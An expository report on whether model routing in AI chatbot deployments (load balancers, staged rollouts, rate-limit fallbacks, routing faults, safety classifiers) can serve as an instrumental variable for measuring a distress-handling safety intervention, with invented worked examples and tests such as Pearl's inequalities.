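# Can model routing serve as an instrument for measuring a safety intervention? Testing its validity from deployment logs

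## What is an instrument, and why might one be needed to measure a safety intervention?

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a variable that shifts who receives a treatment, is as good as random, and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Economists developed the method from the 1920s onward because the people they study usually choose their treatment, for reasons that also affect their outcomes. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts this focus on choice with the tradition of statistics, which began with experimenters assigning fertilisers to plots of land at random.

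Companies that run AI chatbots may have this kind of randomness in their own systems. Their routing sends each request to one of several models or versions of a model. Sometimes the choice has nothing to do with the user, as when a load balancer spreads traffic evenly over the available servers. If one version applies a safety measure more often than another, then whether a request gets that measure depends partly on chance. The company might then be able to use its logs to estimate how much harm the measure prevents among real users, without running a separate trial.

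### Why a plain comparison misleads

For example, the intervention (D) could be a special handling mode for users in distress, with D=1 when the chatbot applies it and D=0 when it does not. Harm (Y) is the recorded bad outcome, such as a conversation that reviewers label harmful. Comparing the rate of harm in conversations with and without the mode would make it look worse than it is, because the mode is meant for distressed users, whose conversations are more likely to go badly whatever the chatbot does. Distress is a confounder (U), an unlogged cause of both the intervention and harm.

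Medicine has the same problem wherever the sickest patients get the best care. Baiocchi, Cheng and Small (2014), in *Instrumental variable methods for causal inference*, analyze data on 192,078 premature babies born in Pennsylvania between 1995 and 2005. Hospitals with high-level intensive care units had 10.9 more deaths per 1,000 deliveries than hospitals without them, because doctors and mothers seek out those units when a baby is in danger. After adjustment for recorded risk factors, the high-level hospitals had 4.2 fewer deaths per 1,000. The estimate using an instrument was 5.9 fewer. The instrument was whether the nearest high-level unit was at most ten minutes further from the mother's home than the nearest ordinary one. The confidence intervals of the two adjusted estimates overlap widely, so the study is better evidence of how wrong the raw comparison can be than of what the instrument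 added.

Logs of AI systems have this defect too. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out that a router can make a larger model look worse by sending it harder queries. They study the effect of the choice of model. This report is about the effect of the intervention, and the route matters only because it changes who gets the intervention.

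An analyst can adjust for covariates (X), the logged facts fixed before the request is routed, such as the prompt, the time and the account type. This removes only the confounding that the covariates capture. A short first message may not show how its writer feels, and any distress the covariates miss still confounds the comparison. A company could also randomize the intervention itself, which would remove the confounding but would mean deliberately withholding a safety measure from people who may need it.

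### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A load balancer splits requests evenly between versions A and B of a chatbot. Half the users are distressed, but the company does not log which ones. Version B applies the intervention more readily than version A, and both apply it more often to distressed users. The intervention halves the risk of harm for everyone who receives it.

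| | Calm users | Distressed users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate under version A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Intervention rate under version B | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Harm if nobody received the intervention | 0.2% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Harm if everybody received it | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Actual harm under version A | 0.19% | 1.7% | 0.945% |
| Actual harm under version B | 0.16% | 1.2% | 0.68% |

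The company sees only the intervention rates and the actual harm in the last column. The true average effect of the intervention is 0.55 − 1.1 = −0.55 percentage points. In a naive comparison that pools both versions, 69% of users who received the intervention are distressed, compared with 37.5% of those who did not. The harm rate is about 0.72% with the intervention and 0.875% without it, a difference of about −0.16 points, which is less than a third of the true effect. Within version B alone, even the sign of the difference is wrong, because the harm rate is 0.70% with the intervention and 0.65% without it.

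More data would not correct the naive difference. With 100,000 conversations on each route, one per user, its standard error is about 0.04 points, so the analyst would be quite sure of a badly wrong figure.

### Potential outcomes and the causal graph

Statisticians define a causal effect using potential outcomes. For each user, Y(1) is the harm that would occur with the intervention and Y(0) is the harm that would occur without it, so the effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so we can at best estimate an average effect, and only if something guarantees that the people being compared are alike.

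The route (Z) is the version that handles the request, with Z=0 for version A and Z=1 for version B. Two more potential quantities, D(0) and D(1), indicate whether the user would receive the intervention under A and under B.

A causal graph shows the same situation with arrows from causes to effects. For a valid instrument, arrows run from Z to D and from D to Y, while U points to both D and Y. The covariates X may point to any of the other variables. Validity also requires that no arrow joins Z and U and that none runs directly from Z to Y.

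Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one does not help predict the other. A collider is a variable that two arrows point to, as the arrows from Z and U point to D. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they had none before. In the invented example, half the users on each route are distressed, but among users who did not receive the intervention, the share is 44% under version A and 25% under version B, because a distressed user rarely goes without the intervention under B.

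*Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (Sharma, 2018) expresses the two missing arrows as independence statements. Z must be independent of U, and independent of Y given both D and U. Since U is not in the data, nobody can check either statement directly.

### The four conditions

The route must change the chance of receiving the intervention, a condition called the first stage. This difference is visible in the logs. In the invented example, the chance is 20% on one route and 60% on the other.

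Assignment must be as good as random. Formally, Z must be independent of D(0), D(1) and the potential outcomes, at least among requests with the same covariates. A load balancer that ignores the request meets this condition by design, and the next section examines how close real routing systems come to it. Even small departures can bias the estimate considerably. If 48% of version A's users and 52% of version B's were distressed, the method described below would give −0.52 in the invented example instead of the correct −0.66.

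The exclusion restriction requires that the route affect harm only through the intervention. Let Y(z, d) be the harm a user would suffer under route z with the intervention set to d. The restriction is then Y(1, d) = Y(0, d) for every user, for d = 0 and for d = 1. This is a strong assumption for two versions of a chatbot, which may differ in tone, accuracy, and how readily they suggest a helpline outside the special mode. The mode itself may also be better written in one version, so that changing the route affects even a user who would have received the mode on either route.

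Random assignment does not make the exclusion restriction hold. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) warns in the lecture slides *Canonical Research Designs IV* that any randomly assigned variable that affects the treatment seems like it should be a valid instrument. Imbens gives two cases in which such a variable may not be.

In a trial of flu vaccination, researchers sent reminder letters to randomly selected physicians and used the letter as an instrument for the vaccine. A physician who got the letter might also have advised patients to avoid exposure, including patients who would have had the vaccine anyway. The economist Joshua Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery to study how military service affects earnings. The lottery numbers were random, but a man whose number made him likely to be drafted might stay in education or leave the country to avoid service, and either could change his later earnings.

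The closest parallel to comparing two chatbot versions is a hospital example in Baiocchi and colleagues' tutorial. Researchers studying light therapy for newborns with jaundice considered using how readily a hospital generally gave the therapy as the instrument. But hospitals that used more light therapy also gave more infant formula, which is thought to be an effective treatment too. Similarly, a team whose chatbot version intervenes more often probably also made other changes with the same aim.

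Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025) note in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* that the exclusion restriction and the independence of the instrument from potential outcomes cannot be tested directly, because both concern unobserved quantities. Some patterns in the data can still refute these assumptions, as a later section explains.

The last condition, monotonicity, is that no user loses the intervention by being moved to the version that gives it more often. In symbols, D(1) ≥ D(0) for every user. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, illustrate how this can fail with two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One admits more people than the other, but if they weigh several criteria differently, the stricter official will admit some applicants whom the lenient one would reject.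 Monotonicity could fail in the same way for two versions of a chatbot. Version A might respond to particular words, while version B, which gives the intervention more often, might respond to the overall direction of the conversation. Some users would then receive the intervention only under A.

### The Wald ratio

Under the exclusion restriction, a user's harm on route z is Y(0) + D(z) × [Y(1) − Y(0)]: the harm without the intervention, plus its effect if the user receives it. Because assignment is as good as random, the users on the two routes are alike on average, and the difference in harm between the routes is

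E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[ (D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ].

Here E stands for an average over users. For anyone who would receive the intervention on both routes, or on neither, D(1) − D(0) is zero, and that user drops out. Monotonicity rules out the value −1. Only users who receive the intervention under B and not under A remain, so the right-hand side equals the share of such users times the average effect on them. By the same reasoning the difference in intervention rates, E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0], is simply their share. Dividing one by the other gives

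(difference in harm between routes) ÷ (difference in intervention rates) = average effect on the users whom the route moves.

The left-hand side is the Wald ratio, named after the statistician Abraham Wald. In the invented example it is (0.68 − 0.945) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.265 ÷ 0.4 = −0.6625 percentage points. For every 100,000 users whom version B brings into the intervention, there are about 660 fewer harmful conversations, whereas the naive comparison would have given about 160. With 100,000 conversations on each route, the ratio's standard error is about 0.10 points, two and a half times that of the naive figure, because dividing by 0.4 enlarges the sampling error along with the difference.

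In the flu trial, for example, the letter raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital stays by 1.5 points. The ratio of the second change to the first is about −12.5 points, with a standard error of 9.0, so the estimate is compatible with no effect.

The numerator, which is the effect of the route, is useful by itself. It is called the intention-to-treat effect in medicine, and estimating it requires only random assignment. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports both the effect of giving human service agents access to an AI assistant and the effect of actually using it, with the random offer of access as the instrument. The numerator is enough for a company that only wants to know whether to replace version A with version B, but the company needs the ratio to find out whether the intervention works.

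### Whose effect is it?

Users who receive the intervention only because of their route are called compliers, and the average effect on them is the local average treatment effect. The other groups are always-takers, who would receive the intervention on either route, never-takers, who would receive it on neither, and defiers, whom the monotonicity assumption rules out. This classification comes from *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993).

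In the invented example, version B moves 30% of calm users and 50% of distressed ones, so 62.5% of the users it moves are distressed. The average effect on the users it moves is 0.375 × (−0.1) + 0.625 × (−1) = −0.6625, which equals the Wald ratio. This effect is larger than the average of −0.55 over all users because distressed users benefit more and version B moves a larger share of them.

The logs cannot show which users these are, because each user is observed on only one route. Some find it hard to care about an average over a group that can't be identified; Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who could hardly "make any sense of" it. Imbens replies that researchers should report what the data can support and admit the limitation, as they would with a drug trial that happened to enrol only men. For a safety intervention, the average's usefulness depends on the decision being made.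 If a company is choosing between A's threshold for intervening and B's, the choice affects exactly the users for whom the route determines whether the intervention happens. Extending the intervention to everyone, or scrapping it, would affect a different group.

Extrapolating to other users is risky. Baiocchi and colleagues discuss a vitamin A trial in which children who were assigned the pills but did not take them died at a rate of 14.1 per 1,000, while the estimated rate for compliers without the pills was 4.8. Groups that differ this much without treatment could easily respond differently to it.

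Fixed types may also be a poor model of a chatbot, whose behaviour can vary between runs on the same prompt. The Wald ratio can still be read as an average effect if, among users of the same kind, whether a user receives the intervention is unrelated to its effect. The ratio then averages the effects on each kind, weighted by the number of users of that kind and how much the route changes their chance of receiving the intervention. With calm and distressed users as the kinds, the weights are again 0.375 and 0.625.

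Without monotonicity, the ratio can be badly wrong. Suppose, in a variant of the invented example, that moving from A to B gave the intervention to 50% of users and took it away from 10%. The first stage would still be 0.4. If the intervention lowered harm by 0.6 points among those who gained it and by 1.6 among those who lost it, the ratio would be (0.5 × (−0.6) − 0.1 × (−1.6)) ÷ 0.4 = −0.35, which understates the benefit for every user whose treatment the route changes. Imbens and Angrist show that the ratio can even be zero or have the wrong sign when the treatment affects everyone in the same direction. If far fewer users lose the treatment than gain it, the error is usually small.

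### When the route has an effect of its own

In the invented example, version B might also lower harm by 0.08 points by itself, perhaps because its tone is calmer with everyone, whether or not the special mode is on. This would be an unmeasured channel, an unlogged path from route to harm that bypasses the intervention. Harm under version B would fall from 0.68% to 0.60%, the difference between routes would become −0.345, and the Wald ratio would become −0.345 ÷ 0.4 = −0.8625. The estimated benefit of the intervention would grow by 0.2 points, although the intervention would be no better than before.

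In general, if the route adds a direct effect δ to everyone's harm, and the first stage is π, then

Wald ratio = average effect on the users whom the route moves + δ ÷ π.

The direct effect, δ, applies to everyone on version B, but the ratio attributes all of it to the minority whom B moved into the intervention. (If δ varies between users but not with the intervention, its average replaces it.) A weak first stage is dangerous because it magnifies this error. With intervention rates only 10 points apart, a direct effect of −0.08 would shift the estimate by −0.8, which is larger in magnitude than the true effect. Under the original rates, a direct effect of +0.265 points would reduce the estimated benefit to zero.

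The intention-to-treat effect remains valid, since replacing version A with version B would still lower harm by 0.345 points. The problem is working out how much of that drop to attribute to the intervention. Intervention rates of 20% and 60%, with harm at 0.945% and 0.60%, would result if the intervention lowered harm by 0.8625 points among the users it reached through B and the tone had no effect. The same rates would result if the intervention lowered harm by 0.6625 points among those users and the tone caused the rest of the overall drop. These four rates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

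## Which kinds of model routing come close to random assignment?

The load balancer in the invented example assigns versions almost at random. Companies also route requests in other ways, most of which depend on the user to some extent. A valid comparison depends on the assignment probability, which is the chance that a request with given covariates gets a given route. If a company sets this probability itself, an analyst can compare requests that had the same probability of each route, since only chance decided which route each one got. If the analyst has to estimate the probability from the logs, they can't correct for anything that affected the route but wasn't logged.

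| Mechanism | What decides the route | Does the company know the assignment probability? | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | A random draw | Yes | Later messages depend on earlier routes |
| Staged rollout | An account's place in the queue | Only if it draws the queue at random | Plan or app version sets the order |
| Load balancing | Free capacity | Sometimes | Region, hour, earlier messages |
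| Rate-limit fallback | Recent use, by one account or by everyone | No | Heavy users and busy hours |
| Routing fault | An error | No | The error hits some kinds of request more |
| Change of version by date | The calendar | Yes, but it is 0 or 1 | Everything else that changed |
| User choice | The user | No | Needs and preferences |
| Classifier | The content of the conversation | Yes, but it is usually 0 or 1 | The same content predicts harm |

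### Experiments, staged rollouts and load balancers

Experiments on features unrelated to safety could also be useful here. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company uses "ongoing experiments" that weigh quality against speed to set how long its reasoning models think by default before they answer. If a model that thinks for longer also recognises distress more often, random assignment in such an experiment would affect the intervention. But longer thinking would also delay the answer and probably improve the rest of it, so the exclusion restriction would be doubtful even though the assignment was random.

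If the company randomly assigns a model to each message, only the first message of a conversation gives a clean comparison, because the answer to one message influences what the user writes next. When the assignment is by account, the analyst has to count accounts rather than messages when calculating the standard error.

Companies rarely keep some users on an old version for long. In the Google paper *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) attributes this to the cost of maintaining old models, product inconsistency and reluctance to withhold a better experience.

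A staged rollout can be as good as a randomized experiment until it is complete. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 gradually to eligible paying accounts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells users who cannot find the model that it may not have reached them yet. If accounts within a plan receive access in random order, chance alone determines whether a Plus subscriber has GPT-6 on a given day. This does not hold across plans, because free users were getting a different model.

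During a rollout, the growing share of users on the new version can also mislead an analyst, even if the order is random. Suppose, in the invented example, that version B goes to 10% of users in one week and 90% in the next, while the number of users stays the same and the share who are distressed rises from 40% to 60%. Pooling the two weeks gives a Wald ratio of −0.14 points instead of the correct −0.66, because most of B's users come from the week with more distressed users. The analyst can recover −0.66 by calculating the differences in harm and intervention rates within each week, averaging each difference over the two weeks, and then dividing the average harm difference by the average intervention difference.

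Load balancers usually have a different problem, a weak first stage, because they mostly spread requests over copies of the same version and companies work to keep the copies identical. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and holds them to "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). If the models meet those standards, the choice of server changes neither the intervention nor harm, so an analyst can learn nothing from it.

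The route is useful only when different versions run behind the same balancer, as in the invented example. Even then, if the balancer favors nearby servers, the route depends on the user's region and time zone. If it keeps each conversation on the server where it began, it assigns the route once per conversation, not once per message.

### Rate limits and routing faults

A rate limit caps how much one account, or all accounts combined, can use a model in a given time. Once usage reaches the cap, further requests go to another model.

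Limits on individual accounts are poor instruments because the user's own behaviour triggers them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers dropped to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours. Someone sending message after message in a crisis is more likely to reach that limit than someone looking up a recipe. For free users, the limit could also vary with the market, system conditions, individual usage and guardrails against abuse, so suspicion of misuse could affect the route. These rules change quickly, and by the time of the GPT-6 rollout, free and Go users had unlimited everyday text chats.

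Falling back to another model when total traffic reaches a limit is more promising, because the limit applies regardless of what any one person has written. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, proposes using such fallbacks as an instrument, but warns that they cluster in busy periods, when users may be doing different work. Comparing requests from the same hour of the same weekday would remove much of this bias, but would not account for a surge caused by a frightening news story, which would both trigger the limit and change who was writing.

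Routing faults are attractive as instruments because nobody chooses whom they affect. In August 2025, a bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the bug affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and the share grew after a load-balancing change on 29 August, peaking at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. InfoQ reports that Anthropic blamed bugs alone and said it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Deliberate downgrading at busy times therefore can't serve as an instrument at Anthropic.

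This fault has several defects as an instrument. Its frequency changed from day to day, and two other bugs overlapped with it from late August. Routing was sticky, so a user who had reached the wrong server was likely to return there. Most importantly, the wrong server made answers worse in general. A fault that changed only the intervention would be an excellent instrument, but the faults that companies notice and write up tend to do broad damage.

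Users' own behavior can also determine whether a fault affects them. In March and April 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to this bug and two other changes, each of which affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Comparing affected and unaffected sessions would partly mean comparing people who take long breaks with people who do not.

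### Changes of version by date

When all users move to a new version on the same day, as when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, no one remains on the old version for comparison. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effects of other changes around that date. Tribbia lists marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal demand among these changes, and points out that looking only at the days around a launch does not help, because the publicity comes at the same time as the model.

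Sometimes harm even determines when a model is replaced. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. If part of that increase was chance, flags would have fallen afterwards anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate how much the return to the older version reduced them.

OpenAI's main published estimate of the effect of its work on distress compares model versions. On 3 October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and support distressed users better. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the rate of responses that fell short of desired behaviour dropped by 65% for severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional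 reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated these figures from real traffic, with the 15 August version as the baseline, and describes no randomly chosen group that stayed on the old version.

The outcome was whether a response fully complied with OpenAI's written guidelines, but a user can still come to harm after a compliant response. In the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began rerouting sensitive conversations. It credits the self-harm figure to the new safeguards and the improved model together.

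These conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. To detect enough of these conversations, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms. If the mix of flagged conversations shifted between August and October, the rate of poor responses could have changed even if the model didn't.

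Some of the improvement almost certainly came from the model, because tests that gave both versions the same difficult prompts also showed an improvement. On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored the old version at 27% compliance and the new one at 92%. Clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new version than from GPT-4o, an older model. Unlike the traffic figures, these tests hold the conversations fixed, but they used cases chosen for their difficulty, so they don't estimate the improvement in ordinary use. Neither the tests nor the traffic figures measure harm to users.

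### Users' own choices

People who choose their model also differ in what they need from it. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Their method bases its estimates on a small randomized experiment and a replay of stored prompts, and uses the logs only to make those estimates more precise. A later section discusses this approach.

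A default setting could serve as an instrument even when users' own choices of setting can't. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium in March 2026, most users kept the new default, although they could have changed it. Anthropic changed the default for everybody at once, so this was another change by date. A company could instead assign defaults at random and use the assigned default as the instrument, which would shift many users' settings without overriding anyone's choice.

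### Classifiers that react to content

The routing most closely connected with safety is also the least random. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that testing had begun (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system decides message by message, the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. From 3 October, ChatGPT instead sent distressed users who had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model to the updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that OpenAI considered just as good on such questions.

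OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also describes plans to route users by predicted age. A system would predict whether someone is under 18 and, when unsure, choose the more protected version of ChatGPT.

Anthropic built a similar system for dangerous knowledge in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged requests about biology now go to Claude Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Both models are less capable than Fable 5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back.

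Users can turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5, and adds that Anthropic is starting to factor in signals of how much it trusts an account.

At first, the Fable 5 system gave weaker help with requests about developing advanced AI models without telling users. AI researchers discovered this in a 319-page safety document and criticised it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company apologised the day after the release and promised to make these fallbacks visible that same week. The change could in principle show how a visible notice affects users, but the silent period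 lasted only days, and many of the people affected were probably following the dispute.

None of these classifier decisions can be an instrument, because the content that triggers them also predicts harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that a classifier replaces the load balancer and sends 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones to version B. Harm would be 0.49% under A and 0.99% under B, with intervention rates of 14% and 72%. The Wald ratio would be about +0.86 percentage points, so an intervention that halves everyone's risk would look seriously harmful.

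Adjusting for the content does not solve this. If a classifier applies a fixed rule to text that the company logs, two requests with identical text always get the same route, so there is nothing to compare once the text is held fixed. If requests with the same logged text get different routes, something unlogged caused the difference. The analyst then has to show that this factor is related to the outcome only through the route, which would not be true of an account's trust score, for instance.

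A different design, called regression discontinuity, uses the rule itself. Classifiers typically produce a score and act when it passes a threshold. Requests that score just above and just below the threshold should be almost alike, so a jump in harm at that point reflects the switch. Another freeCodeCamp tutorial demonstrates the design on synthetic data, with a router that sends a query to the stronger model if its confidence score is below 0.85. This design's results apply only to borderline requests. They also become unreliable if users reword their messages until they pass, and Anthropic tells users who want to return to Fable 5 that editing the message often helps.

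A company could also create a good instrument by moving the threshold slightly up or down at random for different accounts. Users can't see the threshold, and changing it affects only those whose scores fall within the narrow range over which it varies. If the intervention is the switch between models, the exclusion restriction would be far easier to believe than for two whole versions of a chatbot.

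Anthropic's API, which developers use to access its models, already has a small element of chance. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if a developer has enabled fallback but Opus is overloaded or the developer's rate limit is exhausted, the API returns a refusal to a flagged request. Whether a flagged request gets an answer from Opus therefore sometimes depends on capacity. This variation could help measure the effect of refusing, if the analyst excludes cases where developers exhausted their own limits.

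### How a route can reach harm without the intervention

Whether an effect of the route bypasses the intervention depends on what the intervention is. If it is a special mode inside a chatbot, any other difference between the two versions could affect harm through an unmeasured channel. If the intervention is the change of model itself, as in OpenAI's safety routing, the new model's capability and tone are part of it. A company that randomized this switch would need no instrument, because the route and the intervention would be the same thing. The difference in harm between the two groups would measure the effect of the whole package, but would not show which part helped.

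Differences in capability and in what the model refuses are hard to avoid, even when a company presents an update as addressing one thing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the default model on deliberately hard tests. The October version improved on mental health, but its scores for avoiding disallowed answers also rose, from 0.72 to 0.80 on non-violent crime and from 0.785 to 0.91 on exploitative sexual content. It also gave false answers slightly more often on a set of factual questions, 52% against 49%.

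Tone is even harder to measure. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 removed needless caveats and teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". The company said such problems do not always show up in benchmarks, so it may have no number to log.

Delay can affect a distressed person directly. OpenAI said it moved messages from distressed users from reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant to provide helpful responses more quickly. In Claude Code, long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen.

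A visible notice of the switch can also affect users, apart from the change of model, because a person who sees one may feel accused or learn which words to avoid. Under OpenAI's safety routing, users learn of the switch only if they ask, so the same change of model could have different effects at the two companies.

Retries complicate both user behaviour and the logs. Someone who rewords a blocked message creates a second request, which may take another route. If an analyst keeps only the last attempt, the sample depends on whether the user persisted. On Anthropic's API, once a conversation has fallen back to Opus, later messages can go there directly without any marker in the response. Bricken and colleagues therefore advise developers to identify the model from the per-model usage record, because analytics based on the requested model will be wrong. In a study of harm, relying on the requested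 model would put some Opus conversations in the Fable group.

Users who leave can distort the estimate because reviewers can label only the conversations that happen. Suppose, in the invented example, that something about version B makes users abandon a tenth of the conversations that would have turned harmful. Recorded harm under B would drop from 0.68% to about 0.61%, and the Wald ratio would change from −0.66 to −0.83, even though those users may have come to the same harm elsewhere.

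Finally, users share capacity, so one person's route can affect another person's outcome. If version B needs more computing power, people on version A may also wait longer. The potential outcomes in the previous section assume this does not happen, because they make each user's harm depend only on that user's own route and intervention. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes a case in which mismatched load-balancing settings sent too much traffic to some servers, and errors rose for about two hours in total. During such an incident, the server affects whether the user gets an answer.

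### Causal studies of routing logs so far

Researchers have begun to apply causal methods to this kind of data, but mostly to measure quality, cost or engagement, and largely on simulated logs. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router on records that show only the answer of the model that handled each query. They simulate these records by taking two public benchmarks in which every model answered every prompt and keeping one answer per prompt, favouring the more accurate models. On one benchmark, with cost ignored, a router that didn't correct for this selection was 67% accurate. Routers that corrected for it were 83–85% accurate, and one that learned from all the answers was 86% accurate.

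The correction assumes that no unlogged cause affects both the route and the outcome. In the simulation, a model's accuracy on a prompt determined its chance of being selected. The assumption therefore holds only to the extent that the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its text, captures that accuracy. The embeddings captured it well enough for benchmark questions, but the embedding of a short first message may capture much less about a distressed user's state of mind.

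Tribbia compares users on the same version instead of comparing versions. A new version may improve more at programming than at fiction, so programmers and novelists who use it experience different gains, and the method relates those gains to how often people use the product. On synthetic data for 100,000 users, it recovered 81–88% of the true effect before a correction for measurement error, while a comparison that ignored versions recovered 63%. The method is not an instrument, and it assumes that people who use a chatbot for different tasks would otherwise have behaved alike, given a few recorded traits. That would be a strong assumption for harm, because people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings surely differ in risk from those who ask it to debug code.

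The rate-limit tutorial on freeCodeCamp comes closest to the use of routing discussed here. Its intervention is the premium model and its outcome is whether the user completes a task. In its synthetic data for 50,000 users, the premium model raises completion by 6 percentage points. An ordinary regression gives an estimate of 3.3 points, because harder queries go to the premium model, while the instrument gives 6.0, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.7. The compliers are the queries that would have gone to the premium model if no fallback had occurred, about 32% of the total, but the tutorial estimates them as the 15% of queries where a fallback occurred.

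The instrument is valid in this demonstration because the code triggers fallbacks independently with 15% probability, and they affect completion only through the choice of model. The demonstration therefore checks the arithmetic but not whether real rate limits behave this way. The tutorial warns that users may notice a worse answer and give up. This would violate the exclusion restriction if a message about the limit drove them away, but not if the worse model did, since the model is the intervention in this demonstration.

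A web search in December 2026 found no published test of whether routing is a valid instrument for measuring harm to users, and this tutorial was the nearest match. Companies may have run such tests internally, since they hold the logs and often the assignment probabilities.

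## Which patterns in the data would prove an instrument invalid?

A test of a routing instrument could begin with just the route, intervention and harm columns of the log. These columns can never confirm that the instrument is valid, because the exclusion restriction and random assignment both concern quantities the log does not contain. An invalid instrument could also produce any data that a valid one could, because allowing a direct effect or a biased assignment only adds to the patterns that are possible.

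Some patterns could not come from a valid instrument, whatever the unlogged causes are. If a log contains one of them, at least one assumption must be false.

### Pearl's inequalities

Judea Pearl found a general rule for such patterns in 1995, in a paper now online as *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013). With two routes, an on/off intervention and a yes-or-no harm label, the rule follows from counting people.

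Divide all users into those who would come to harm without the intervention, Y(0)=1, and those who would not, Y(0)=0. Anyone on version A who goes without the intervention and stays unharmed has Y(0)=0. Anyone on version B who goes without it and comes to harm has Y(0)=1. Under the exclusion restriction, the route cannot change a user's Y(0), and under random assignment, both routes have the same share of users with each value. The two observed shares therefore cannot add up to more than 100%:

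P(Y=0, D=0 | Z=0) + P(Y=1, D=0 | Z=1) ≤ 1.

Swapping the routes gives a second inequality, and the same argument for users with the intervention gives two more. The general formula covers variables with more values. For each level of the intervention, each outcome has a highest share across the routes, and these highest shares cannot add up to more than 1.

An inequality fails when harm differs greatly between routes among users with the same intervention status. A moderate difference can arise even when the instrument is valid, as it is in the invented example. There, harm among users without the intervention is 0.99% under version A and 0.65% under version B, because B leaves fewer distressed users without the intervention. The inequalities limit how large a difference such hidden causes can explain. Pearl compares them to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which limits the correlations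 between particles that hidden causes can explain, and says the test can "screen out very bad would-be instruments".

The invented example shows how bad an instrument would have to be for the data to prove it invalid. The table gives each combination as a share of all users on the route.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention, harm | 0.155% | 0.42% |
| Intervention, no harm | 19.845% | 59.58% |
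| No intervention, harm | 0.79% | 0.26% |
| No intervention, no harm | 79.21% | 39.74% |

The largest of the four sums is 79.21 + 0.26 = 79.47%, far below 100%. The two inequalities for users with the intervention would hold at any level of harm, because the intervention rates of 20% and 60% add up to only 80%. The other two could fail only if more than 20% of all conversations on a route were harmful. Actual harm is below 1%, so the test cannot detect an invalid instrument here.

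Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, use the same quantities to bound the direct effect when the route is random. In the invented example, their formula implies that if nobody received the intervention, switching from version A to version B would change harm by between −20.5 and +59.5 percentage points, a range so wide that any company would already have assumed it.

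### Sharper inequalities under monotonicity

Monotonicity, the assumption that nobody loses the intervention by moving from A to B, gives much tighter limits. Everyone who receives the intervention under A would then also receive it under B, and would have the same outcome. The share of users who receive the intervention and come to harm must therefore be at least as large under B as under A, and so must the share who receive it and stay unharmed. For users without the intervention, the comparison runs the other way. For y = 0 and y = 1:

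P(Y=y, D=1 | Z=1) ≥ P(Y=y, D=1 | Z=0)

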